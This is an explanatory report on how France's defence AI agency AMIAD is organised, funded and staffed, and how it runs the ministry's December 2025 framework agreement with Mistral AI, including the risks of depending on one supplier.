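# How France's defence AI agency AMIAD oversees the Mistral AI framework agreement

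## What are AMIAD and the Mistral AI agreement of December 2025?

In December 2025 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces awarded a framework agreement to Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops language models. The agreement lets the armed forces, the ministry's departments and several public bodies linked to the ministry use the company's models, software and services. The ministry made the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD, the ministerial agency for defence artificial intelligence) responsible for running the agreement. AMIAD reports directly to the minister.

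A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, which enables it to draft, summarise, translate and answer questions. A framework agreement (*accord-cadre*) is a contract in which a buyer and a supplier fix terms in advance for separate orders that the buyer places later. An affiliated body here means a public organisation that has ties to the ministry but its own legal personality. The armed services and the ministry's directorates have no legal personality of their own, and French officials usually refer to these internal users together as the "armies, directorates and services".

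Neither the ministry nor Mistral AI has published the contract. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from the ministry's announcement of 8 January 2026, a statement Mistral AI posted on LinkedIn, and press reports that draw on both, sometimes without distinguishing between them.

### The agency

The government created AMIAD by a decree of 23 April 2024, which took effect on 1 May. The Ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence* (2024) gives its legal form as a *service à compétence nationale*, a unit of central government with a nationwide remit. Such a unit has no legal personality, so AMIAD cannot itself be a party to a contract. When it manages one, the buyer is the State, acting through the ministry.

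The same instruction lists three sites. The main one is at Bruz, near Rennes in Brittany, on the grounds of an IT centre belonging to the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the ministry's arms procurement directorate. The agency's management, general secretariat and technical staff work there. The researchers are at the École polytechnique in Palaiseau, south of Paris, and a further branch is at Balard, in Paris. Ministry texts for the general public tend to mention only Bruz and Palaiseau, which is why some accounts count two sites instead of three.

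*Défense et IA* (2024), a set of AMIAD slides for a talk at a French AI conference, describes the agency's purpose as transforming the armed forces and speeding up the use of AI in operations and administration. The slides also give a shorter version, which is to put AI into production. The ministry already had many AI projects at that point. *L'IA enjeux de défense*, the Ministère des Armées' press kit for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, counts more than 400 use cases, some of them working systems already with the forces and others only ideas. AMIAD's job is to turn more of those ideas into working systems.

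How wide that job is can be seen in AASSDN's *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* (2026), a ministry text that an association of former members of the French special services republished. The ministry sorts defence AI there by where it operates:

- inside weapons, sensors and robots;
- in support of operations, for example in image analysis, intelligence, cybersecurity and help with quick decisions;
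- in back-office functions such as personnel, health, finance and infrastructure.

A general-purpose language model is most obviously useful in the last two. The ministry also insists in this text that AMIAD produces and integrates AI systems itself, as well as issuing technical guidance. Mistral AI therefore supplies an agency that has its own engineers.

Bertrand Rondepierre, an engineer, has directed AMIAD since its creation. He began his career at the DGA, worked with the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani on France's 2018 national AI strategy, and then held management posts at Google Research and Google Brain, where he led research projects on generative AI. On 29 January 2025, he told members of parliament that he was in charge of carrying out the ministry's AI strategy and that his essential task concerned the uses of the technology, according to the transcript in Theatrum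 Belli's *Audition du directeur de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)* (2025).

ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI*, an article on the events of March 2025, reported that AMIAD had about a hundred staff and a €300 million budget, and planned to triple its staff by 2026. Other published figures measure different things. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* gives €130 million as the 2024 allocation for the ministry's AI strategy, due to double by the end of the current military programming law, the statute that plans defence spending over several years. In the official record of the Assemblée nationale, the member who opened Rondepierre's hearing cited a figure of more than €2 billion by 2030, which he or she attributed to the minister.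 That money is for defence AI as a whole and includes large projects such as Asgard, the ministry's classified supercomputer. None of these figures shows what the ministry pays Mistral AI.

AMIAD's remit has grown since the agreement. In June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, opened a new building at Bruz and declared defence AI an essential security interest of France, a status that allows exceptional purchasing procedures under European law. AMIAD has to put the decision into practice (Ministère des Armées, *Intelligence artificielle : L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, 2026).

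### The company

Mistral AI was founded in 2023, and one of its founders, Guillaume Lample, is its chief scientist. The company has no connection with the Mistral air-defence missile built by the arms maker MBDA, a point Army Recognition clarified because the shared name causes confusion in defence circles. The Gentle Light's *Mistral lands French military deal as France boosts homegrown AI* reports that investors valued the company at roughly $13.6 billion by the time of the announcement, after a €1.7 billion funding round in 2025.

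Mistral AI's products include models that reason in several languages, models that take images as well as text, tools for programmers, and software that extracts text, handwriting and tables from scanned documents, according to Army Recognition. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* reports that the company's consumer assistant, Le Chat, passed a million downloads in its first two weeks.

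For a defence ministry, the more important feature is probably where the software can run. Many AI companies keep their best models on their own servers, and customers send their data there to get answers. Mistral AI also sells versions that customers install on machines they control, either in their own buildings or in a private cloud (computing capacity that a provider reserves for one client). A ministry that does this can keep its documents inside its own network.

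The French armed forces are one of several public customers of Mistral AI. TechRepublic mentions the company's work with a Singapore government agency on robotics and cybersecurity, an alliance with the German defence start-up Helsing, and a plan that France and Germany announced in late 2025 to bring AI from Mistral AI and the German software company SAP into public administration. Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*, a piece of investor research, adds a June 2025 partnership with Luxembourg that includes the country's defence ministry. The Franco-German plan was also meant to lead to framework agreements, by mid-2026, but it covers civilian administration and is separate from the defence agreement.

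### The announcement of 8 January 2026

The ministry announced the agreement on Thursday 8 January 2026. According to Leo Marchandon's Reuters report of the same day, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, the ministry said that its armed forces, directorates and services, and affiliated public entities, could now use Mistral AI's models, software and services. AMIAD would oversee the agreement.

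Marchandon names three affiliated bodies:

- the CEA, the atomic energy commission;
- ONERA, the aerospace research office;
- SHOM, the naval hydrographic and oceanographic service, which charts the seas.

He introduces the three bodies with "such as", and Army Recognition uses "including". Both phrases mark them as examples, so the agreement may well cover other bodies that neither report names.

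The contract was about three weeks old by then. Army Recognition, citing the ministry's press release, dates its notification to 16 December 2025, and Sacra gives the same date for the award. A French public buyer notifies a contract by formally sending the signed copy to the supplier, which brings it into effect. The agreement therefore dates from December 2025, although much of the press coverage places it in January.

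Reports differ slightly on AMIAD's role. Marchandon and The Gentle Light both say the agency oversees the deal, and The Gentle Light adds that it will oversee deployments, while Army Recognition says it leads and steers the framework. AMIAD belongs to the ministry that is buying the technology, so it is not the outside inspector that "oversee" can suggest. Rondepierre spoke about the deal as one of its makers, saying that with Mistral AI's technology, "we consolidate our position and prepare the armed forces for future challenges".

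The clearest statement on hosting comes from Mistral AI, which wrote on LinkedIn, "Our solutions will be deployed on France's own infrastructure", and presented this as a guarantee of full control over critical data and technologies. The Gentle Light attributes the same commitment to the ministry, but its page condenses another outlet's story, so Marchandon's attribution to the company is safer. There is little reason to doubt the commitment, which suits both parties, but its wording is vague. "France's own infrastructure" could mean a ministry data centre, the classified supercomputer, or servers run by another part of the State, and these differ considerably in who can access them and how secret the data on them may be. Army Recognition reports that the contract centres on secure deployment options such as on-premises and private-cloud environments, but does not specify which of them the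 ministry will use for which data.

In the same statement, Mistral AI also promised to fine-tune models on defence data for operational needs. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset so that it better handles, for example, military abbreviations or the layout of a maintenance report. DefenseMirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026) adds that users would gain access to the company's scientists and engineers as well as its products. If so, the "services" in the ministry's wording include skilled labour.

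Marchandon also notes that the deal builds on an earlier cooperation agreement, a memorandum that Rondepierre and Lample signed at Palaiseau on 4 March 2025. The Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025) describes the memorandum as covering joint research and the development of certain products for the French forces. The memorandum and the framework agreement are easy to confuse. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026), a short page from April 2026, summarises the company's work with the agency in nearly the same terms as the memorandum and does not mention the framework agreement.

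The same caution applies to reports of results. In October 2026, *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) listed drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and the Pendragon robotics unit as uses of the ministry's "partnership" with Mistral AI, a word that could cover both the memorandum and the agreement.

### Price, length and text

The price of the agreement is undisclosed, according to Army Recognition and The Gentle Light, and no ceiling has been made public. Not all French defence AI contracts are this secret. On 10 December 2025, six days before the notification to Mistral AI, Airbus announced a framework contract with the DGA, in which AMIAD also has a part, to build AI components into the weapons, information, communication and cybersecurity systems of the French forces. *Airbus French Armed Forces AI Integration* (Joint Forces News, 2025) reproduces the Airbus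 release, which gives the contract's value as up to €50 million. That figure is a ceiling, and the eventual orders may come to much less, but it gives outsiders an idea of the contract's scale.

Army Recognition calls the agreement a three-year contract, but Marchandon's report from the day of the announcement gives no duration, and no public official text confirms one. Three years is plausible. If that is correct and the period runs from notification, the agreement will expire in December 2028.

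Because the contract is unpublished, outsiders also do not know which models it includes, whether it covers new versions automatically, who owns a model that Mistral AI has fine-tuned on military data, or on what grounds either side may end the arrangement. Some press coverage fills such gaps with guesses. Army Recognition, for instance, describes in detail how soldiers could use the tools to translate manuals, search maintenance libraries and work through captured documents, but says openly that it inferred these uses from the breadth of the agreement and Mistral AI's catalogue. These guesses are sensible, but they are not known contract terms.

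### Main dates

- March 2024: the ministry announces its strategy for defence AI.
- 1 May 2024: AMIAD comes into being.
- 4 March 2025: AMIAD and Mistral AI sign a cooperation memorandum, the March 2025 protocol.
- 16 December 2025: the ministry notifies the framework agreement to Mistral AI.
- 8 January 2026: the ministry announces the agreement.

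## What powers does AMIAD have, and where do they end?

AMIAD's director can sign defence contracts, controls the agency's own budget unit, and acts as the ministry's technical authority on AI. Those powers are enough to run a contract like the one with Mistral AI. But much of defence AI is outside AMIAD's control, because the DGA has kept many AI programmes and their budgets. AMIAD also relies on other parts of the ministry for much of its purchasing, recruitment and computing.

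Two texts define the agency. Its founding decree, number 2024-376, sets its missions. The Ministère des Armées instruction of 4 September 2024 refers to the decree for those missions and describes the organisation post by post. Rondepierre signed the instruction, which is public and lists his own powers. An instruction ranks below a decree, and the ministry can change it with less formality. This one predates the agreement by fifteen months and does not mention Mistral AI. It shows who at the agency would normally deal with such a contract, but the actual arrangement may differ.

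### A unit of the ministry

In *Ordre du jour*, his address announcing AMIAD as armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu (2024) compared the agency to the atomic energy commission (CEA) of 1945. The comparison fits AMIAD's ambition better than its legal form. The CEA can sign contracts in its own name, whereas a contract that AMIAD's director signs binds the State, and a supplier would have to bring any claim against the State.

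Theatrum Belli's *Création d'un laboratoire dédié à l'IA et de la robotique* (2026) reports that AMIAD and ENSTA, a State engineering school, signed an agreement on 18 February 2026 to set up a joint laboratory for robots and drones. Government departments normally sign such agreements, and doing so does not change AMIAD's legal position.

Rondepierre told deputies in January 2025 that the agency needed the political backing of a direct link to the minister. He said this was because it was inventing new ways of working and had to accept the risk of mistakes (official record of the hearing, Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025).

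The director accounts for his work in an executive committee, which the minister chairs and which defines the ministry's AI strategy. Under the instruction it has four other permanent members:

- the chief of the defence staff, who commands the armed forces;
- the head of the DGA;
- the secretary-general for administration;
- the director-general for digital affairs.

The ministry must also tell its internal inspectorate, the Contrôle général des armées, when the committee meets, and the inspectorate may send someone.

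The director of AMIAD is not a permanent member of the committee. He carries out a strategy that the minister decides with four senior officials, one of whom runs the directorate with which AMIAD most often has to share its work. The instruction gives the committee no role in individual contracts, so it did not require the committee to approve the Mistral AI agreement, although the members may well have discussed it.

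The director has more freedom day to day than this suggests. When the deputy Aurélien Saintoul asked who gave him his orders, Rondepierre replied that he worked under the minister's responsibility and was free to choose what he thought useful in AI. He said that in practice he consulted the armed forces, the DGA and the secretariat-general for administration and tried to combine their needs. He called this a balancing act that was working well for the moment.

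### Contracts, money and technical opinions

Under the instruction, the director can sign defence contracts and chairs the related contract commissions. The instruction does not define these commissions, but their name suggests internal panels that examine contracts before they are signed. If so, the same person leads the examination and then signs, so an independent check has to come from elsewhere. The instruction also sets no amount above which a contract must go to the minister or the DGA, though other ministry rules may.

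AMIAD's director can sign contracts, but the agency's purchasing cell conducts only some procedures itself and monitors others that the DGA conducts on the agency's behalf. The Mistral AI agreement could have come through either route. The ministry has said that AMIAD runs the agreement, but not who negotiated it or who signed it for the State.

The director is also responsible for AMIAD's operational unit (*unité opérationnelle*) in the State budget. The French State divides its budget into programmes, then operating budgets, then operational units, where officials commit the money. The director can decide how to use the unit's money, but others decide how much it receives. The agency's finance cell requests funding during the annual update of military programming, when the ministry adjusts its multi-year spending plan. An Assemblée nationale opinion on the 2025 budget describes defence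 AI as a priority of that update.

As the ministry's technical authority for defence AI, AMIAD's director issues opinions, which his technical sub-director prepares. The instruction does not make these opinions binding or set out what happens if another service ignores one. AMIAD's technical staff may also label defence AI products and, where appropriate, certify them. The instruction contains no rule against deploying products without a certificate, though such a rule could turn certification into a real power.

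For Mistral AI, AMIAD's power to sign and its budget unit matter most, because a buyer that controls the orders and the money can insist on technical conditions without relying on its technical opinions. Those opinions matter more for systems that AMIAD does not buy, where they may be its only influence.

### Who would handle a contract like this one

The instruction divides a supplier contract among several small teams, which it calls cells, and the sub-directorates above them.

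| Part of the work | Who handles it at AMIAD |
|---|---|
| Working out with users what they need | Products and use cases sub-directorate |
| Contract strategy and purchasing procedure | Purchasing cell |
| Legal and ethical questions | Legal and ethics cell |
| Tracking commitments and payments | Finance cell, with a DGA service |
| Signature | Director |
| Deadlines, risks, quality of deliveries, dealings with the supplier | Project management sub-directorate |
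| Technical examination | AI and security experts of the technical sub-directorate, with the quality, certification and data cell |

AMIAD's secretary-general oversees its purchasing, finance and legal cells, leads its thinking on the legal and contractual side of AI, and represents its position within the ministry. Questions such as who owns a model that a supplier has fine-tuned on military data would presumably go to the secretary-general first. The agency's lawyers support the purchasing cell and work with the ministry's legal directorate, so AMIAD does not settle such questions entirely on its own.

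The secretary-general also oversees a partnerships cell, which sets up and monitors agreements with companies, schools and public authorities and helps the research team find partners. The March 2025 protocol with Mistral AI, which includes joint research, seems to fall to this cell, and the framework agreement to the purchasing cell. Mistral AI may therefore deal with two AMIAD teams under two documents, though both teams report to the secretary-general, which should limit confusion.

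Once a contract is running, the project management sub-directorate does most of the work. Its head plans how AI products go into service, monitors deadlines and quality, manages risks, and organises relations with subcontractors, suppliers and the firms that fit products into existing systems. The head also makes agreements with other producers of defence AI, inside the ministry and in industry, when several of them work on one project. If Mistral AI delivered a model late, or one that did not work with a ministry application, this sub-directorate would probably be the first to deal with the problem.

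The head of products and use cases is concerned with whether a product suits the people who will use it. This official oversees user training, integration, maintenance and later changes, and coordinates the needs of the armed services. By default, the same person is also AMIAD's deputy director and runs its daily business, which gives users' interests a strong position inside the agency, at least on paper.

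AMIAD can change much of its internal structure without outside approval. The director may create, abolish or change cells that handle support functions or particular tasks, and the agency forms project teams as it needs them. A dedicated team for Mistral AI would fit these rules, though the ministry has not announced one.

### What stays with the DGA

When the ministry set up AMIAD, it chose not to move all its AI work and the related money into the new agency. Rondepierre told the deputies that the minister had announced €1.8 billion for defence AI and that "we" had decided not to transfer all of it to AMIAD. He said many programmes remained with the DGA under their usual managers.

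His example was the future unmanned combat aircraft. The deputy Frank Giletti pointed out that the 2025 budget bill allowed the ministry to commit €700 million to it and asked what share would pay for AI. Rondepierre gave no share, explaining that he did not run the programme. Much of the money for an aircraft has little to do with AI, but the case shows that AMIAD can be responsible for the ministry's AI strategy without controlling one of the most important uses of AI. Rondepierre added that AMIAD sometimes met reluctance from those who did have control.

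AMIAD could do some work alongside the programme. Rondepierre said that it had asked French companies with demonstration systems whether they could fly them soon, and that it was working with the air force to gain access to simulators. AMIAD wanted to train and test flying software in simulation before considering real aircraft. He would not give a date. AMIAD depended on the companies for demonstrators and on the air force for simulators.

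Cooperation with the army had gone further by then. Rondepierre named the army's technical section as a partner and mentioned an anti-drone gun with computer-assisted aiming, which the army had shown at an exercise on the Larzac plateau in southern France. AMIAD can evidently contribute to a weapon without managing its programme.

The Airbus contract of December 2025, which the DGA awarded and on which AMIAD collaborates, shows how work is usually divided when AI is added to an existing military system. According to Airbus (2025), the work covers information systems that Airbus Defence and Space and Airbus Helicopters already deliver to the forces. It begins with Spationav, the French maritime surveillance system, where AI is to merge the system's own data automatically with satellite data. The release that Joint Forces News reproduced also mentions intelligence, cybersecurity and the management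 of military telecommunications networks as possible later uses.

Within a week of each other, then, the ministry had two AI framework agreements under different management. The difference seems to reflect what each supplier provides rather than the technology, since both agreements concern software that learns from data. Airbus adds AI to systems it has already built, and the DGA is the natural buyer because it manages those systems. Mistral AI supplies general models that many parts of the ministry can use, so they do not obviously belong to any single weapons programme. The ministry has not published a rule for dividing responsibility this way, but the pattern fits its budget. According to an Assemblée nationale budget opinion from October 2025, digital work for weapons and equipment remains with the defence staff and the DGA, mostly under the programme that pays for equipping the forces.

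The border between AMIAD and the DGA will probably cause more trouble as AI spreads into weapons. An AMIAD model can run inside a ship or an armoured vehicle only if the manufacturer makes the onboard systems open to outside software. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reported on 2 November that the DGA had begun a broad review of its contract clauses to get suppliers to deliver open systems that can take in AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. This would help AMIAD a good deal, but the DGA writes and enforces the clauses.

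The DGA is also responsible for industrial policy on defence AI, and AMIAD assists it. AMIAD does not report to the DGA but relies on it for part of its administration. The DGA centre at Bruz recruits staff for the agency and helps with security and everyday services, and a DGA service works with AMIAD's finance cell on contract payments.

The agency's role also limits its powers. Rondepierre stressed that AMIAD is a builder of tools, not an operational service, and that the forces decide how to use those tools. AMIAD does not own most of the data it needs. He said intelligence, logistics and tactical data are held in separate systems with different levels of secrecy, under rules designed for paper documents in safes. His main concern for 2025 was finding lawful and technically sound ways to combine the data, which a contract for better models does not provide.

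### How much money the agency has

The published figures for French defence AI are easier to compare side by side.

| Amount | Date or period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| €130 million | 2024 | The ministry's AI strategy for that year |
| €300 million | Reported in March 2025 | AMIAD's budget |
| €1.8 billion | Cited by Rondepierre in January 2025 | Defence AI money that the minister had announced |
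| About €2 billion | 2024 to 2030 | Defence AI as a whole, in the figure deputies used |
| €1.08 billion to commit, €843 million to pay out | 2026 budget bill | The ministry's digital policy and its new digital commissariat |

The first two figures are hard to reconcile if both are annual, because even the planned doubling of the strategy's funding would bring it only to €260 million. The €300 million therefore probably covers several years.

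The last row has two amounts because French budgets separate what officials may commit in new contracts from what they may pay out during the year. A multi-year contract can require a large commitment at the start and payments much later.

AMIAD has its own line in the 2026 budget. *Amendement n° II-2424* (Rimbert, Laporte and colleagues, 2025) identifies it as action 67.08 of programme 212, the ministry's support programme. In the amendment, deputies proposed moving €10 million from international relations to the agency to speed up the deployment of French AI and pay for field experiments. But the *Projet annuel de performances*, the official annex to the 2026 budget bill, describes action 67 as staff costs for ministerial offices and the bodies attached to them. Money for a supplier such as Mistral AI would normally come from another part of the budget, so knowing the size of AMIAD's line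 would reveal little about the agreement.

It is unclear how much AMIAD can spend on contracts in 2026 and 2027. *Loi n° 2026-791* (2026), which updates the military programming law, adds €36 billion to total defence spending for 2026 to 2030, but AMIAD's share cannot be worked out from that figure.

### Staff

Rondepierre started on 1 February 2024, three months before the agency existed. He began with existing ministry teams, including about fifty experts who joined AMIAD from September. By 1 January 2025 the agency had 105 people, and he expected 115 within a few months. The target was 300 experts in 2026. A ministry text that AASSDN republished in March 2026 still described 300 recruitments as a plan for the end of that year, but this does not show how many people had joined.

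About three-quarters of the new posts were technical. Rondepierre also wanted one employee in ten to come from the military, or about thirty people by the end of 2026. These officers and others with operational experience would stay for two or three years, then take what they had learned about AI back to their services. Most of the engineers had to come from civilian life, because the civil service had few AI specialists. State pay scales for digital jobs gave him some freedom, but not enough to match private salaries. He thought pay no longer prevented hiring, though he expected many of his experts to leave for companies eventually.

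According to the Sénat, the ministry planned about 240 additional full-time posts for AI and digital transformation for 2026, but these were for the whole ministry, and some will have gone to services other than AMIAD. Even at its full strength of three hundred people, AMIAD would be small for its task. It would have to develop products, advise on weapons programmes, do research, examine outside software and manage suppliers for a ministry with more than 260,000 employees.

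### The digital commissariat

The largest open question about AMIAD's powers is whether it will remain a separate agency. On 1 September 2025 the ministry created the Commissariat au numérique de défense (CND, the defence digital commissariat), with General Erwan Rolland as its first head, to bring together the ministry's scattered digital services. According to the Ministère des Armées' press release on the reform, *Réforme du numérique au ministère* (2025), the CND took over the missions and resources of three bodies: the directorate-general for digital affairs, the joint directorate that ran the ministry's networks, and the agency that managed complex digital projects. The ministry also announced in the release that AMIAD "will join the CND in 2026".

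Rondepierre was more cautious in January 2025, when he told deputies that AMIAD would join eventually, after it had finished growing, and that one could start thinking about a possible convergence from the end of 2026. Seven months later, the ministry committed to 2026 in a press release. The October 2025 budget opinion for the Assemblée nationale gives the end of 2026 as the deadline and says the ministry delayed the move because it did not want a reorganisation to slow the agency's growth.

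There is no public sign that the move has taken place. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026), published on 13 November, still described AMIAD as the ministerial agency that develops AI for the French forces. The article is about a planned international centre that will work on common methods for evaluating military AI and leave others to build AI services. Its passing description of AMIAD is modest evidence, since the agency could keep its name inside the commissariat. But with a few weeks of the year left, the merger still appears to be pending.

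AMIAD and the Commissariat au Numérique de Défense already depend on each other. The commissariat hosts the ministry's AI supercomputer and supports its operation, while AMIAD decides what it is used for and develops those uses. The commissariat also buys in its own name. In June 2026 it published *Réalisation en mode agile des produits constituant l'infrastructure d'hébergement cloud non classifiée* (2026), a notice for framework agreements to build the ministry's unclassified cloud. Any Mistral AI model that runs on that cloud would be an AMIAD product hosted on the commissariat's machines.

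Rondepierre saw advantages in joining. He said in 2025 that he had to spend time on hosting and would rather concentrate on putting applications into service, while a single operator provided the computers, software and cloud. He also expected to stay attached to the minister. Anne Le Hénanff, a deputy who had reported on the defence budget, supported the effort to simplify the ministry's digital organisation but asked how much autonomy AMIAD would keep. Her concern is reasonable given the difference in size, as the commissariat has about 6,500 people. If AMIAD became one of its departments, General Rolland or a successor would stand between AMIAD's director and the minister.

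The agreement would survive such a change without a new contract, because the buyer is the State, whichever office manages it. The 2024 instruction gives the head of AMIAD, as the agency is now set up, the budget unit and the right to sign contracts, but a new text could move both to the commissioner. AMIAD's engineers could then go on choosing and testing Mistral AI's models while someone else approved the orders.

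## Why did the ministry turn to Mistral AI when it was hiring its own experts?

AMIAD hired engineers to build the ministry's most sensitive AI in-house and to judge what the ministry bought from others, but its director never meant to build everything. Large language models are very expensive to develop, and Mistral AI already had some that the ministry could run on French machines. Buying them saved time but left the ministry relying on one company for new versions.

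### Three ways of working

On 29 January 2025, almost eleven months before the agreement, Rondepierre told deputies that the ministry had concentrated on outsourcing in recent decades and that digital technology required a change (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Bertrand Rondepierre*, 2025). He called this change *ré-arsenalisation*, a word that recalls the State arsenals that once built France's weapons. He argued that a ministry that wanted to be competent in AI needed people who could make AI products, and he pointed to civilian AI companies such as Mistral AI as evidence.

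He then listed three ways in which the agency works:

- *faire*, doing the work inside AMIAD;
- *faire faire*, having a partner do it;
- *faire avec*, doing it together with a partner, because the ministry's confidential data cannot circulate freely.

The agreement with Mistral AI seems to combine outsourcing with joint work. The ministry buys models that the company has already trained, which requires little joint work. Fine-tuning those models on military documents requires more, because the company's engineers probably have to work where the data is kept.

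Rondepierre also told deputies that he looked for companies offering the right level, price and timing, and that when he found one, he had no reason to ask his own teams to develop a product. This makes in-house development the second choice, which is surprising from the head of an agency that was supposed to bring skills back into the ministry.

Rondepierre said the State needed its own capability for some uses, which explains much of the hiring. His example was nuclear deterrence, where no outside supplier would be acceptable at any price. AMIAD had also shown in 2024 that it could deliver a product, a chatbot for the ministry. But in *Bertrand Rondepierre*, a Ministère des Armées interview from before the agreement, he said it was "not realistic to want to produce everything ourselves" and that the agency would start by mastering existing technologies.

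In-house experts also make the ministry a better customer. Someone who has trained models can tell whether a supplier's price is fair or its explanation for a delay is plausible. AMIAD has recruited for purchasing too. The Ministère des Armées' job advertisement *Acheteur marchés publics* is for a buyer to work on the agency's contracts under its strategic purchasing manager.

When Lecornu announced AMIAD in March 2024, he wanted France to master AI so that it would not depend on other powers. Buying from Mistral, a Paris company, fits that aim, though it makes the ministry dependent on a supplier.

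### The case for Mistral AI

Rondepierre told the deputies that the ministry chose Mistral AI for its French roots and its internationally recognised skills. Few suppliers of large language models could offer both.

He also thought that both sides gained from the relationship. The ministry got the company's know-how, and Mistral AI could tell other customers that it developed products for the armed forces, which made it look serious. The company would also learn from the work, since few of its other customers, he said, worked on satellite images or on hyperspectral images, which record many more bands of light than an ordinary camera and can help distinguish materials.

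It is harder to say how well Mistral AI met his own criteria. The price is secret, so outsiders cannot judge it. The timing clearly favoured buying, since AMIAD had about a hundred people in January 2025 and Mistral AI already had models on the market. Mistral AI's technical level is open to dispute. Szczepanski (2026), in *Mistral AI*, argues that the company is less powerful than the industry's leaders and has turned this weakness into a commercial advantage by selling integration, local deployment and control of data.

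That criticism is fair, but it matters less in defence than elsewhere, because a stronger model is of little use to an army that cannot let it read military documents. Arthur Mensch, Mistral AI's chief executive, made this argument under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence on 12 May 2026. He said that France could not let Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, scan the French army's code (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch*, 2026). Mensch has an obvious interest in making this argument, but a ministry that accepts it will choose among the models it can control, even if better ones exist.

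The preference for French models appears deliberate. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, observed in April that France had emphasised Mistral AI's models for defence over those of foreign companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Rondepierre also warned against turning Mistral AI into a defence company, because too much specialisation would distract it from its original business and help nobody. He did not spell out the financial reason, which is that civilian customers partly fund the research behind the models, and the ministry benefits from that research. Mensch told the inquiry that the company would spend €1 billion on research and development in 2026, far more than AMIAD could.

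Mistral AI still earns most of its revenue from civilian customers. Mensch estimated from memory that public-sector customers worldwide brought in about 20% of its software revenue, and French ones about 10%. Defence can account for only part of the public-sector share. He named the carmaker Stellantis, the bank BNP Paribas and the oil company TotalEnergies among its French clients.

Mistral's defence work has nevertheless spread. The uses that Thierry listed in October 2026 ranged from arms contracts to a robotics unit. Airbus, which sells to both civilian and military customers, signed an agreement with Mistral on aerospace in May 2026 and has since extended it to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). This does not yet make Mistral a defence specialist, but its best engineers have limited time, and military projects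 could take up too much of it without any sign of this in the revenue figures.

### From partnership to contract

The relationship existed before any publicly known formal document. Rondepierre told the deputies in January 2025 that AMIAD had "established" a partnership with Mistral AI. Later in the hearing, the deputy Emmanuelle Hoffman said that the minister had announced the cooperation, and asked about the "future" partnership. Both descriptions may have been right if the two sides had agreed to work together but not yet settled how.

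They signed the March 2025 protocol five weeks later, at the opening of AMIAD's research centre in Palaiseau. The Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration du pôle recherche de l'AMIAD par Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (2025), a programme for journalists, allowed only five minutes for the signature, between the minister's speech and the unveiling of a plaque. The head of Kyutai, another French AI laboratory, also spoke that evening, so the agency was on good terms with at least one other AI organisation besides Mistral AI.

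The ministry described the contents in its press release, the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025). The partnership would have two parts:

- joint research on multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), robotics, automation and models that run on board equipment;
- the industrialisation of certain products for French defence, which means turning them from prototypes into something the forces can use widely.

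The ministry described the protocol cautiously, writing that AMIAD and the company had "begun" a strategic rapprochement and still calling the partnership a future one. It gave no price, quantity, deadline or duration, and did not promise Mistral AI exclusive rights. As described, the protocol committed the two sides to working together in certain areas, but did not oblige the ministry to buy anything or prevent it from working with a competitor.

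Research could begin under the protocol, but to order software for thousands of users, the ministry needed a contract with prices and delivery terms. The framework agreement followed nine months later. The protocol had given the two sides time to get to know each other, which was useful to AMIAD and probably gave Mistral AI an advantage over any competitor. It did not settle how the ministry would award a contract.

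### What dependence could cost

Lecornu worried about other powers, but a French supplier can also raise its prices, change owners or stop offering a product. These changes would affect the ministry more as its staff relied more on the models in their daily work.

A price rise is the most ordinary of these risks. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked Mensch what would happen to customers who had reorganised their work around AI if suppliers then raised prices sharply. Mensch said companies invest heavily at first because they know they can raise prices and margins once they have captured supply and demand. He was talking mainly about the American giants, but any supplier has the same incentive if its customers would find it hard to leave.

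The agreement's fixed terms should give the ministry some protection until it expires, perhaps in December 2028. Mensch said that customers who run Mistral AI's software on their own infrastructure pay for the machines themselves and pay the company for a licence and services. If the ministry's contract works this way, the licence and service charges could go up at renewal.

The ministry would have some bargaining power. Mistral does not depend on it for revenue, but does benefit from the prestige that Rondepierre described. A public quarrel with the French armed forces would damage a company that sells itself as the sovereign choice.

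Chatelain asked whether Americans could buy Mistral AI. Mensch answered that venture capital funds held less than 30% of the company. He said he would have liked European funds, but there were none. He added that the company turned down takeover offers and aimed eventually to list on a stock exchange. He was under oath, but his answer describes his present intentions and does not bind future shareholders. French law requires government approval before a foreign buyer takes control of a company in a sensitive sector such as defence, so a hostile sale is less likely than a gradual change in the company's priorities under new investors.

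Rondepierre himself raised the possibility that open models could come to an end. A developer releases a model openly by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training, so that others can download, run and modify it. Mistral AI became known for doing this, and Mensch still describes it as one of the leaders in open models. If the company stopped, the copies AMIAD had already downloaded would still work, but AMIAD would not get new versions, and the old ones would soon be outdated because the field moves so fast. The ministry's right to keep using models whose weights Mistral AI does not publish after the agreement ends depends on the licence terms.

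### Could AMIAD take over?

AMIAD says its own people could step in if it lost access to outside technology. Rondepierre told the deputies that the agency had to rely on partnerships and on technologies controlled by foreign private companies, but that its growing skills should enable it to act alone, for example if open models disappeared. In the ministry's interview he went further, saying that if France lost access to some technologies, "we would thus be able to do the work ourselves".

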